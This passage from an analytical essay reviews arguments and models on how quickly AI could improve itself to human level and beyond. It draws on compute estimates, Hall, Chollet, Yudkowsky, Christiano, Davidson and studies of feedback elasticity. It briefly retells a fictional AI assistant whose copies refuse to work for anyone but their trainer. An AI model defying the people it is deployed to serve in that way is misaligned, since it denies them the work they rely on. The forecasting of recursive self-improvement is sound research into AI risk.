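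He also thought memory would be less of a problem than Izhikevich's experience suggests. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes estimated it holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, or roughly a millionth of what Izhikevich needed.

In December 2025 he added an example to support his view that careful imitation wastes computing power. A programmer had tried to reproduce the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, in every detail, and had struggled to make the copy run at full speed on a PC with a clock a thousand times as fast. Imitations good enough to play the games had run on ordinary PCs in the 1990s.

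The same post describes a discrepancy that Byrnes could not explain. The ratio of the computing used in training to the computing needed to run the finished system is about ten million times smaller for brains than for an extrapolation from language models. Brains may have a much more efficient learning algorithm, or the comparison may leave out something important that they get from evolution. The factor of 1,000 that Cotra added is much smaller than this discrepancy, so anyone who rejects that factor needs a good reason to think that a machine's ratio would be close to the brain's.

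Byrnes went further in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), guessing that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022. If those models used about 10^24 FLOP (my round figure, not his), the new system would need 10^21. A card delivering 10^14 useful FLOP per second could supply that in about four months. The childhood would still take months, despite the much lower total, because it would run on one card instead of hundreds of chips. Spread over a thirty-year childhood, 10^21 FLOP is only about 10^12 per second, a tenth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

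Byrnes also thought that once a brain-like system did anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, even without improving its own design. His evidence was the human brain, whose design has to fit in a fairly small genome. People invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design. This is a good reason to believe that a compact learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that people will find it soon. Byrnes estimated that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

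### Chips for a day and for five minutes

The formula for T also gives the number of chips that bhauth's "5 minutes to 1 day" would require. The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and developers typically get about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. The table shows how many H100s running at this lower rate would complete a machine's childhood in a given time, first with the lifetime figure alone and then with Cotra's factor of 1,000. The last column shows how far an electrical signal travels at 10^8 metres per second while the learner lives through five milliseconds, the shortest interval between two firings of a neuron.

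| Training time | Chips for 10^24 FLOP | Chips for 10^27 FLOP | Signal distance per 5 ms of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79 | 79,000 | 16 km |
| 140 days | 207 | 207,000 | 6 km |
| 1 week | 4,100 | 4.1 million | 300 m |
| 1 day | 29,000 | 29 million | 43 m |
| 5 minutes | 8.3 million | 8.3 billion | 15 cm |

Assuming a twenty-year childhood would reduce the chip counts by about a third. Every row uses the same amount of computing, about 700,000 chip-hours for 10^24 FLOP. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $1.4 million, whether it takes a year or a day. Byrnes, citing Cotra, put the price at about $10 million in 2019.

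AI companies already have enough chips to do a childhood's worth of computing in about a day, if 10^24 FLOP is the right total. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic had trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours.

Compressing a childhood into five minutes would be much harder. In late 2025 a leading AI company had roughly one to two gigawatts of computing hardware for all purposes, equivalent to about 0.7 to 1.3 million H100s. The 8.3 million chips needed would draw about 12 gigawatts, as much as six to twelve such companies. That was a large share of the world's AI hardware at the time. Stocks have grown since, but Cotra's factor of 1,000 would raise the requirement to more than eight billion chips.

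Even a developer with enough chips would have to connect them. Dividing the brain among more chips gives each one a smaller piece, which weakens Byrnes's argument about short connections because many more signals have to cross between chips. With 400 chips, each piece is a cube 13.5 millimetres across. With 29,000 it is about 3 millimetres across, and with 8.3 million it is half a millimetre. A faster childhood also leaves the signals less time to cross. In a 140-day childhood, a signal could travel six kilometres during five milliseconds of the learner's experience, so the size of a data centre is no obstacle. In a one-day childhood it could travel 43 metres, which is awkward for a machine of 29,000 chips. In a five-minute childhood it could travel 15 centimetres, and eight million H100s cannot fit in that space.

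The five-minute estimate therefore requires either special hardware that does far more computing in far less space, or an algorithm whose distant parts rarely need to communicate. bhauth had an idealised parallel machine in mind, and better chips would help. But the brain's fastest nerve fibres can carry a signal across it in a millisecond or two, so an algorithm that closely copied the brain might well depend on such fast signals between distant parts.

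### Models that have passed the lifetime figure

When Cotra wrote her report, the largest training runs were below 10^24 FLOP. Developers now use far more. Jared Kaplan published new data on Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN notes that this includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and reward.

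Outside estimates suggest that the leading models used more than 10^24, though an upper limit of 10^26 does not prove it. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the first training of the Opus 4 models. After the announcement, he considered a figure four times lower, or about 75 human lifetimes of computing. For Claude Fable 5.0, a more powerful model, he considered 3 × 10^26, or 300 lifetimes.

These figures are evidence against the plain lifetime anchor as a description of present methods. Companies would have little reason to pay for 75 lifetimes of computing if one were enough to get the same result. Networks of this kind evidently learn less from each operation than a child does, as Cotra expected.

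Her adjusted version has held up better. It put the median at 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and models trained on less than a tenth of that already do a lot of skilled work. If such models are close to transformative, her medians of 10^31 to 10^38 were much too high, and she should have given the anchor more than 5% weight. Her argument from companies has also weakened somewhat. No developer had tried a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2020, so the absence of a transformative model was weak evidence about what such a run could achieve.

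The number of operations has also proved an unreliable guide to ability. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on them. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, which Kaplan took as a sign of how much reinforcement learning can add. Cotra had expected the computing requirement to fall as algorithms improved, possibly below 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP that falls well short of human level with one algorithm may therefore reach it with a later one.

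None of this tests Byrnes's version, because he assumed a kind of algorithm that these models do not use. If he is right, hardware that could run such an algorithm through the equivalent of a childhood in 140 days has been available for years, but nobody has discovered the algorithm yet.

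## The view that self-improvement stalls or cannot be hurried

The estimates from childhood and from lifetime compute both assume that a machine that starts to improve will keep improving until it reaches human level, and that faster hardware will get it there sooner. Some sceptics think self-improving systems stall, usually at a low level. Others think a capable mind needs years of experience that nobody can hurry. A person can hold one view without the other. Hall took the danger of stalling seriously, but he expected machines to get through a lifetime of human learning in weeks.

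### The bootstrap fallacy

According to Hall, many researchers in AI and cognitive science thought the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit was a fallacy. Their evidence was that learning programs had been getting stuck for decades. Hall agreed that this was true of many programs, but asked whether it had to be true of all. He used "universality" to mean the level of ability, if there is one, at which a program can keep improving itself forever.

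Bootstrapping to human level requires much less than universality. A machine that stalled just above the ability of an average adult would have reached human level without being universal. So a proof that all self-improvement eventually stops would rule out bootstrapping to human level only if it also showed that the improvement stops below that level.

One argument that self-improvement stalls at a low level is that no known brain improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they never form some concepts, and they would not build a chimp-level AI however long they tried. People also learn language and much else in fixed phases, then settle into a fairly static understanding of the world.

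Hall replied that humans have almost the same genes as chimpanzees but have achieved vastly more. He also pointed to the Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than ours but whose technology, on the evidence he had, hardly changed for 100,000 years. He thought such a large difference in results could only come from a difference in kind, and that a general ability to learn would explain it. bhauth's argument similarly starts from small genetic changes that brought large gains.

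If they are right, a small design change near human level can greatly raise the limit on what a mind can do. But evolution made that change, and no chimpanzee could have made it to itself. A machine that started with the wrong design might also be unable to correct it. Culture may also explain part of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, as Henrich believes, in which case the design change explains less.

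### Programs that ran out of steam

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among seven topics for study. Hall thought the attempts of the next half-century fell into two groups. Some programs learned from experience, but only within an area their programmers had marked out. Others were more general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

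AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, came closest to the self-improvement people wanted. AM began with elementary ideas about sets. It used rules of thumb to vary and combine them, kept the results its rules rated as interesting, and arrived at familiar ideas such as prime numbers. Eurisko could also apply its rules to the rules themselves and so change its own methods of discovery, an early case of self-modification. Both programs seemed to work well at first and then stalled.

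Hall attributed this to the difficulty of searching. Every discovery gives a program more material to combine, so the number of possible next steps grows faster than the number of discoveries. A hundred concepts make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Unless the program also gets much better at choosing which combinations to try, it spends nearly all its time on useless ones. Hall saw the same limit in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection.

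Evolution has this problem too, and by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Because it didn't, Hall inferred that some technique must keep the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and that programmers might be able to copy it. This is a good reason to doubt that stalling is inevitable, but evolution took billions of years, so it gives no reason to expect self-improvement to be fast.

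The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang described another kind of stall in a *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, which compares self-improving AI with a compiler that translates its own code. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces faster code. The old compiler translates it, and the new compiler then translates its own source code, which gives a faster version of itself. Repeating the step gains nothing, because the source code has not changed. All the improvement came from the programmer's ideas, and the compiler could apply them to itself only once.

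Chiang also questioned whether a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to produce someone with an IQ of 350. The blogger cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, answered that a step from 300 to 301 sounds much easier, and that fifty such steps would reach 350. This works only if the system can find another improvement after each step, and the compiler cannot. Cowtrix's better reply is that developers have made AI systems more capable by giving them more computing power, without understanding the resulting networks. Unlike a compiler, which does not improve by being run again, a network can learn from further training.

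### Does fast learning have to be narrow?

Every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that make it prefer some explanations of its experience to others. Stronger assumptions allow faster learning but rule out more of what the learner could learn. Hall reported an argument that any learner fast enough to be useful must therefore be narrow.

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, made a similar argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence is always specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human.

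Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) His example was a program that predicts coin tosses. One program always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this probability of heads:

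P = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The general program starts by estimating a 50% chance of heads, and after 150 heads and 75 tails its estimate is 67%. With the coin that lands heads 73% of the time, its estimate will be close to the right figure after a couple of hundred tosses. It then does nearly as well as the specialised program, and it can handle any other bias too. In a world with regular patterns, a program can be general and lose little accuracy. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all conceivable worlds, and in most of those, past observations don't help a learner predict the future.

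If heads and tails strictly alternate, Laplace's rule settles on a 50% chance of heads and never predicts the alternation, which a person would see almost at once. So a learner's assumptions can stop it at a low level, as sceptics say. But the human brain has biases too and still reaches human level, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a machine's biases must stop it any earlier.

### People and institutions

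The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, has pointed out that people and institutions also improve themselves without runaway growth in their abilities. Chollet gave examples of self-improving loops, in which better robots can build better robots, a larger empire can raise a larger army, and investors can reinvest their profits. He thought such loops usually grow linearly or level off, because another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or opponents react. He also thought that most human intelligence lies in tools and culture. Children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence. He expected civilisation as a whole, rather than any single mind, to create advanced AI.

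Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. That is a fair answer to the claim that progress is linear, but it supports continued improvement much better than it supports speed. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which is longer than a childhood. On speed, Yudkowsky argued that feedback loops run at very different rates, and that signals travel far faster inside a computer than between people.

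He argued that evolution never had to design a brain that could develop alone, because human babies have always had people around them, so the failure of isolated children doesn't show that such a design is impossible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. Chollet could answer that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while most intellectual work has neither.

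Hall's favourite reply to the bootstrap fallacy also concerns an institution, the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old and becomes set in their ideas. Science as a whole seems to have no such limit, because new scientists with different biases keep replacing their predecessors, and sooner or later somebody's assumptions fit the problem. If people can build one machine of human ability, they can build many and let them work as a community, so Hall concluded that unlimited improvement is possible.

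Yudkowsky would not consider a community necessary. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who, led by four chess masters, discussed their moves on an online forum. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently, so one better mind might do the work of a very large group. But Kasparov had learned from a whole chess culture, and one game is weak evidence about research.

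Hall's argument has a more serious gap. It starts with machines that already match human scientists, so although it is the best reply to the bootstrap fallacy, it barely applies to the climb to human level. A community of chimpanzees doesn't do science, and a thousand copies of a weak program might all get stuck at the same point.

### Limits of logic and the cost of testing

The computer scientist Yampolskiy collected more theoretical objections in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. Physics limits how much any machine can compute, some problems have no solution, and nobody can improve on perfect play at checkers. These limits also apply to human brains, so they can't explain why a machine would stop below human level.

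Yampolskiy also offered a proof by contradiction that a program cannot rewrite itself to solve a problem it was previously unable to solve. If it did, the rewriting would be part of how it solved the problem, so it would have been able to solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. But this counts everything a program could ever become able to do as something it can already do. By that standard a newborn can already do calculus, so the proof does not rule out learning in the ordinary sense.

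Another result, which Yampolskiy credits to Mahoney, is that the nth version of a self-rewriting program can be only slightly more complex than the first, where complexity means the length of the shortest description. The difference can grow only with the logarithm of n, because anyone with the first version could recreate the nth by running it and counting, and a number as large as a million takes only about 20 bits to write down. Mahoney inferred that such a program would gain very little knowledge. But complexity in this sense is a poor measure of ability. A perfect chess player, for example, has a short description, because the rules of chess fit on a page and perfect play follows from them with enough computation.

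Yampolskiy's point about self-understanding is more relevant. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and people can read their own DNA without knowing how it produces their intelligence. Perhaps every system is too complex to understand itself. He called this the Munchausen obstacle, and thought it unclear how far above human ability a machine would have to be to begin understanding itself. He guessed that a system would need roughly human intelligence to start recursive self-improvement, though he did not rule out a weaker one. A lack of self-understanding makes self-modification difficult, but it matters much less for self-training, which doesn't require a network to understand its own weights.

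A system also has to test whether a change has helped. Yampolskiy noted that a new version may be better at chess but worse at poker, and that small errors can accumulate unnoticed until they do serious damage. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) thought that testing would take more time than anything else. He wrote that a programmer needs more than 10,000 games to confirm a 1% improvement in a chess program, which takes a home computer about a day.

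Even 10,000 games are too few for a firm conclusion. If two equally strong programs play that many games without draws, there is about a one in six chance that the first will win by 5,050 to 4,950 or more. Ruling out luck with reasonable confidence takes about 40,000 games for an advantage of that size, and four times as many for an advantage half as large. But thousands of computers can play these games at the same time, so testing a finished player needn't take long. Testing a new way of learning is slower, because the machine has to learn everything again before it can be tested. If a childhood takes 140 days, as Byrnes estimates, a developer could try fewer than three such changes a year in sequence.

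AI is easier to test below human level than above it, because people have plenty of tasks of known difficulty with answers they can check. Turchin expected measurement to become much harder once a machine could do all of these tasks. He also expected diminishing returns from each kind of improvement, such as better hardware or better code. But he counted about thirty kinds, and their effects might multiply, in which case thirty gains of 10% each would make a 17-fold improvement. He concluded that AI could become somewhat superhuman even if no improvement helped it find the next.

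### The argument in 2026

Sceptics now make similar arguments about language models. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. He argued that copies of one model share the same training, so their work converges without new and varied input. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and he saw no reason to expect equal progress elsewhere. He cited an experiment in which agents handled the engineering in a research project but failed to recognise a hopeless approach and start again.

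This is close to Hall's description of earlier programs that could learn only within an area laid down in advance, though the area is now far larger. A loop with a reliable checker is also not really closed, because each check gives the model new information. Salvaggio's objection is strongest where nobody can write such a checker, as in choosing which research question is worth asking.

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. On current data, he estimates that the feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple model shows what this could mean. Suppose that each unit of progress leads to r further units through the help of better AI. If r is less than 1, the total from one unit of outside effort is

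1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When r reaches 1, the process needs no outside effort. If Naam's estimate means that r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, AI's help multiplies human progress by only 1.11 to 1.25. The system still improves, but progress would slow to a halt if people stopped working on it.

Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He argues against the runaway growth of superintelligence. If feedback is weak, AI could still reach human level, but people would have to do much of the work. The strength of the feedback can also change as machines take over more of the research.

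### Fast minds and slow projects

Hall combined a high estimate of machine speed with a low estimate of how fast AI would take off. He calculated that if computing kept getting cheaper at its usual rate, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same price. It could then read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks, including the learning and experience behind it.

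Yet he thought that ordinary human-level machines would not be enough to start unlimited improvement. That would take a community of machines at the level of research scientists, which he put at an IQ of about 140. Scientists take years to develop a theory, and engineers take years more to turn it into software, with early versions full of bugs. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared. The two-week figure applies to a finished program on mature hardware and excludes the time needed to invent the program.

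Hall expected delay partly because he thought early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But machines have become useful for building AI much earlier in their progress toward human level than he expected. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software.

Yudkowsky also expected research to speed up less than the researchers' thinking. In his reply to Chollet, he guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but ran their experiments on ordinary computers might make progress fifty times faster. He guessed that computers a thousand times as fast might speed up ordinary researchers by at most five times. He based neither figure on measurements, but both fit the pattern of Amdahl's law.

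### Can anyone hurry experience?

The best-known statement that childhood has no shortcut comes from Chiang's 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*. In it, a company sells digients, digital pets that can learn to talk, and Ana Alvarado spends years raising one named Jax. When a robotics company declines to invest in digients, she reflects that it takes twenty years to create the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible".

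In computing, data are incompressible if no program shorter than the data can produce them. Ana seems to mean that no shorter set of rules can replace experience. A learner would then need a fixed amount of experience, but a faster computer could still get through it in less time. bhauth can accept the whole claim if it is about subjective time, since a fast enough machine could go through the full twenty years in five minutes of clock time. The claim also doesn't imply that a machine needs as much experience as a person. Yudkowsky pointed out that we can't infer from a learner's need for *some* experience whether it needs three decades or three days.

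Even in the story, raising a digient does not take a fixed amount of clock time. New digients take a few months of subjective time to learn to see, move and understand solid objects, and the company runs them fast enough to finish this in about a week. It switches to normal speed once they are ready for language and social life, because their trainers are human. The digients' equivalent of sleep can still run at high speed, so trainers in America, England and Australia teach them around the clock. If a child sleeps a third of the time, the same arrangement would cut twenty years to a little over thirteen.

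Chiang's characters cannot speed up contact with other minds. In the novella, researchers copy digients that can read, leave them on virtual islands with libraries of text and software, and run them at high speed. The digients keep up their school routines for a while, then abandon them and lose their skills. Later groups have automated rewards and hardships to motivate them, and some keep their skills, but none makes any progress towards advanced technology. Another owner concludes that a mind needs cultivation by other minds. Similarly, according to cowtrix, Chiang's *New Yorker* essay compares a program of average human ability, running a hundred times faster for a year, to an average person locked in a room for a century with one programming task.

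These outcomes are Chiang's inventions, so they are not evidence that real machines would behave in the same way. They do make the requirement clear. Let h be the years of learning that need live contact with people or physical things, and s the speed-up for everything else. A twenty-year childhood then takes

T = h + (20 − h) / s

If h is five years, no hardware can bring the total below five years. If h is zero, the total depends only on s.

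The story also suggests how h might shrink. A later breed of digient happily studies with tutoring software for weeks of subjective time. It needs far less human attention than Jax's breed and does better on mathematics tests. But these digients are obsessive and want to do only one thing, whether or not they are good at it. Ana tells the robotics company that a large enough population of well-educated digients could one day teach each other at high speed, though she is far from confident that this would produce a genius. So even in Chiang's world, the limit would disappear if machines became good enough teachers.

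Language models have already weakened the case for live contact. They learned to converse and write programs largely from text, which records the experience of a great many people. In fields where a program can check answers, it can also respond to a learner's mistakes, which text cannot do. The best remaining case for a large h concerns skills that people rarely write down and that no program can check, such as judging whom to trust.

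Even a slow childhood would need to happen only once, because a developer can copy a mind that has finished it. The copies would have the original's faults as well as its skills. In the novella, a digient named Andro becomes an excellent personal assistant, and a company tries copies of him. Every copy refuses to work for anyone but the man who trained him, so the company has to return to earlier saved versions and teach those again.

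## The view that the climb runs through years of research shared by people and machines

In the fourth view, developers build a model, use it to help build the next one, and hand over more of the work as the models get better at it. This successor research differs from Hall's stalled programs and bhauth's five-minute childhood, which both involve a single machine that improves itself. It starts while machines are still worse than people at research as a whole. If the view is right, progress toward human level speeds up gradually over several years, with people doing nearly all the work at first and very little by the end.

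The early part of this shared research is already happening. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes how current models speed up the development of their successors by helping people write code and prepare training tasks. In September 2026, programmers and their AI agents saved 7.38 billion changes on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Developers use some of this code to train new models.

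But faster progress doesn't prove that AI is getting better at improving AI. Sunehag calls self-improvement recursive only if each system can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the previous system needed, including machine computation. Suppose a thousand copies of a model find in a week what ten people would have found in a year. The copies finish sooner but do roughly twice as much work. Progress can therefore accelerate even as each improvement takes more work, as long as developers keep adding machines.

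### Mediocre improvers before excellent ones

The best-known argument for a gradual climb comes from *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world.) Christiano observed that a crude version of something is usually easier to build than a good one, so somebody will probably build it first. He also thought that a crude version of a human-level machine would be almost as useful as the real thing. It follows that people will have machines that are mediocre at improving AI before anyone has one that is excellent at it, and research will already have sped up by then.

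According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky agreed that a mediocre self-improver would come before an excellent one, but thought it might come only a month or even an hour before. He also doubted that a cruder version has to be nearly as useful as a better one. Chimpanzees have almost all the machinery of a human brain, but far less than a tenth of human technology. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every model as useful as they can, so usefulness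 should rise more smoothly in AI.

Christiano has been right about the order of events for language models, which wrote useful code well before they could do a researcher's whole job. But his argument doesn't specify how long the gradual stage would last, and a month would be very different from ten years.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably do so within a year. He extended the method of Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. He thought AI could do less than 1% of the tasks at the time. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, so his estimate covers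 only the last part of the climb, whereas bhauth's starts from the equivalent of a newborn.

Davidson measured the distance in effective compute, which gives credit for better algorithms as well as for more computing:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on training

Effective compute rises eightfold if algorithms become twice as efficient, chips do twice as much computation per dollar, and the developer spends twice as much. Davidson guessed that training a system able to do every task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20% of them. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

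Davidson first assumed that nobody used the new AI systems for research. In a simple calculation, effective compute in the largest training runs then grew about 3.2-fold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase took eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks gave twelve years. He then let AI take over research tasks as it became able to do them, which sped up both the work on software and chips and the growth of the economy that funded it. This cut the twelve years to five. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years.

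| Chance of taking no longer than this | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, AI research | Davidson's own guess, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years |

AI takes longer to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing 100% in AI research (software and chips together) than in the wider economy, because it reaches 20% earlier there. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson suggested that when AI can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it may already do 40% or 50% of those in AI research. He added that a brain ten times bigger might then be enough to do the rest within a year, much as a larger brain separates humans from chimpanzees.

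The model can't settle the disagreement with Yudkowsky, because Davidson assumed that abilities rise smoothly with effective compute and that developers reach human level without an entirely new kind of algorithm. The model also leaves out data and delays in deploying AI. Davidson's own range is wider than the simulation's partly for these reasons.

Later forecasters have disagreed about how much partly automated research speeds up progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

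Davidson's more recent work looks at what happens after AI research is fully automated. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation with software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, growth became infinite within six years. Growth in a real economy can't be infinite, but the result suggests that feedback could overcome diminishing returns for a while. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that feedback through software alone would keep progress accelerating. The figures are 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. By then, machines would already equal people at AI research, so we can learn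 little from these forecasts about how machines reach that level.

### When improvement sustains itself

Before automation is complete, the pace of progress depends heavily on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this help would be enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips.

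Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. For small changes, the elasticity of Y to X is

ε = d log Y / d log X

In the main feedback loop, more efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model helps developers find further algorithmic improvements faster. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.8%, the strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

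Better algorithms also affect the search for the next ones directly. One good idea may suggest others, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Economists have measured this direct elasticity in industries from farming to semiconductors and found it well below 1. Adding it to the strength of the loop gives the total elasticity, and progress accelerates by itself if

direct elasticity + (capabilities to algorithms × improvement to capabilities) > 1

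where "capabilities to algorithms" means the response of capabilities to better algorithms, and "improvement to capabilities" means the response of the rate of improvement to greater capabilities.

The threshold is 1 because growth is a percentage. When algorithms are 1% better, the yearly improvement has to be more than 1% larger for the growth rate to rise. If it is less than 1% larger, the growth rate falls, although the algorithms still get better.

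If the direct elasticity is 0.3 and the loop has a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.7, and each doubling of efficiency takes 23% longer than the last. If models become so much more useful in research that 1% more capability speeds up improvement by 2%, the strength of the loop rises to 1 and the total to 1.3, and each doubling takes 19% less time than the last. The table compares these cases, assuming the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

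| Total elasticity | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |

If the total stayed at 1.3, efficiency would become infinite after 5.3 years, so in practice it has to fall at some point.

Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear reactor to argue that a small change near a threshold can have a huge effect. A chain reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.999 dies away, while one with a factor of 1.001 keeps growing. But in this model, total elasticities of 0.999 and 1.001 give almost the same result for a long time. If the first doubling takes one year, ten doublings take 10.03 years at 0.999 and 9.97 years at 1.001. A reactor also responds quickly because each round of the chain reaction takes a tiny fraction of a second, whereas developers usually need weeks or months to train a large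 AI model. Crossing the threshold could eventually make an enormous difference, but it would not cause an immediate jump.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. They assume that efficiency and research effort, which includes staff, experiments and AI labour, have both been tripling each year, so tripling effort eventually triples efficiency. For the feedback to sustain itself, seven extra points must therefore be enough to triple research productivity, which is a gain of about 15% per point with continuous compounding.

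Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing the older model with the newer one raised its research productivity by 15%.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

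Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and making people faster at their own tasks speeds up only part of the research. A gain of 9% per point corresponds to a feedback strength of about 0.56, where the threshold is 1. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers, the strength would be only 0.14 to 0.28. This is roughly in line with Naam's estimate that feedback needs to be five to ten times stronger.

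But this is an average, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. If effort has also been growing tenfold, the threshold returns to 15%. Effort may well have grown faster recently, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

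AI can reach human level without crossing the threshold, because companies keep adding people and chips. If the strength stayed at 0.56 and those additions continued at a steady rate, progress would eventually run about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback. At 0.14 to 0.28, it would run 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

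### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

The feedback may weaken if research runs short of something that better models can't replace, which could be people's judgment about which ideas to pursue. If agents do most of the work but lack that judgment, adding more agents would mainly produce more proposals for the same few people to assess.

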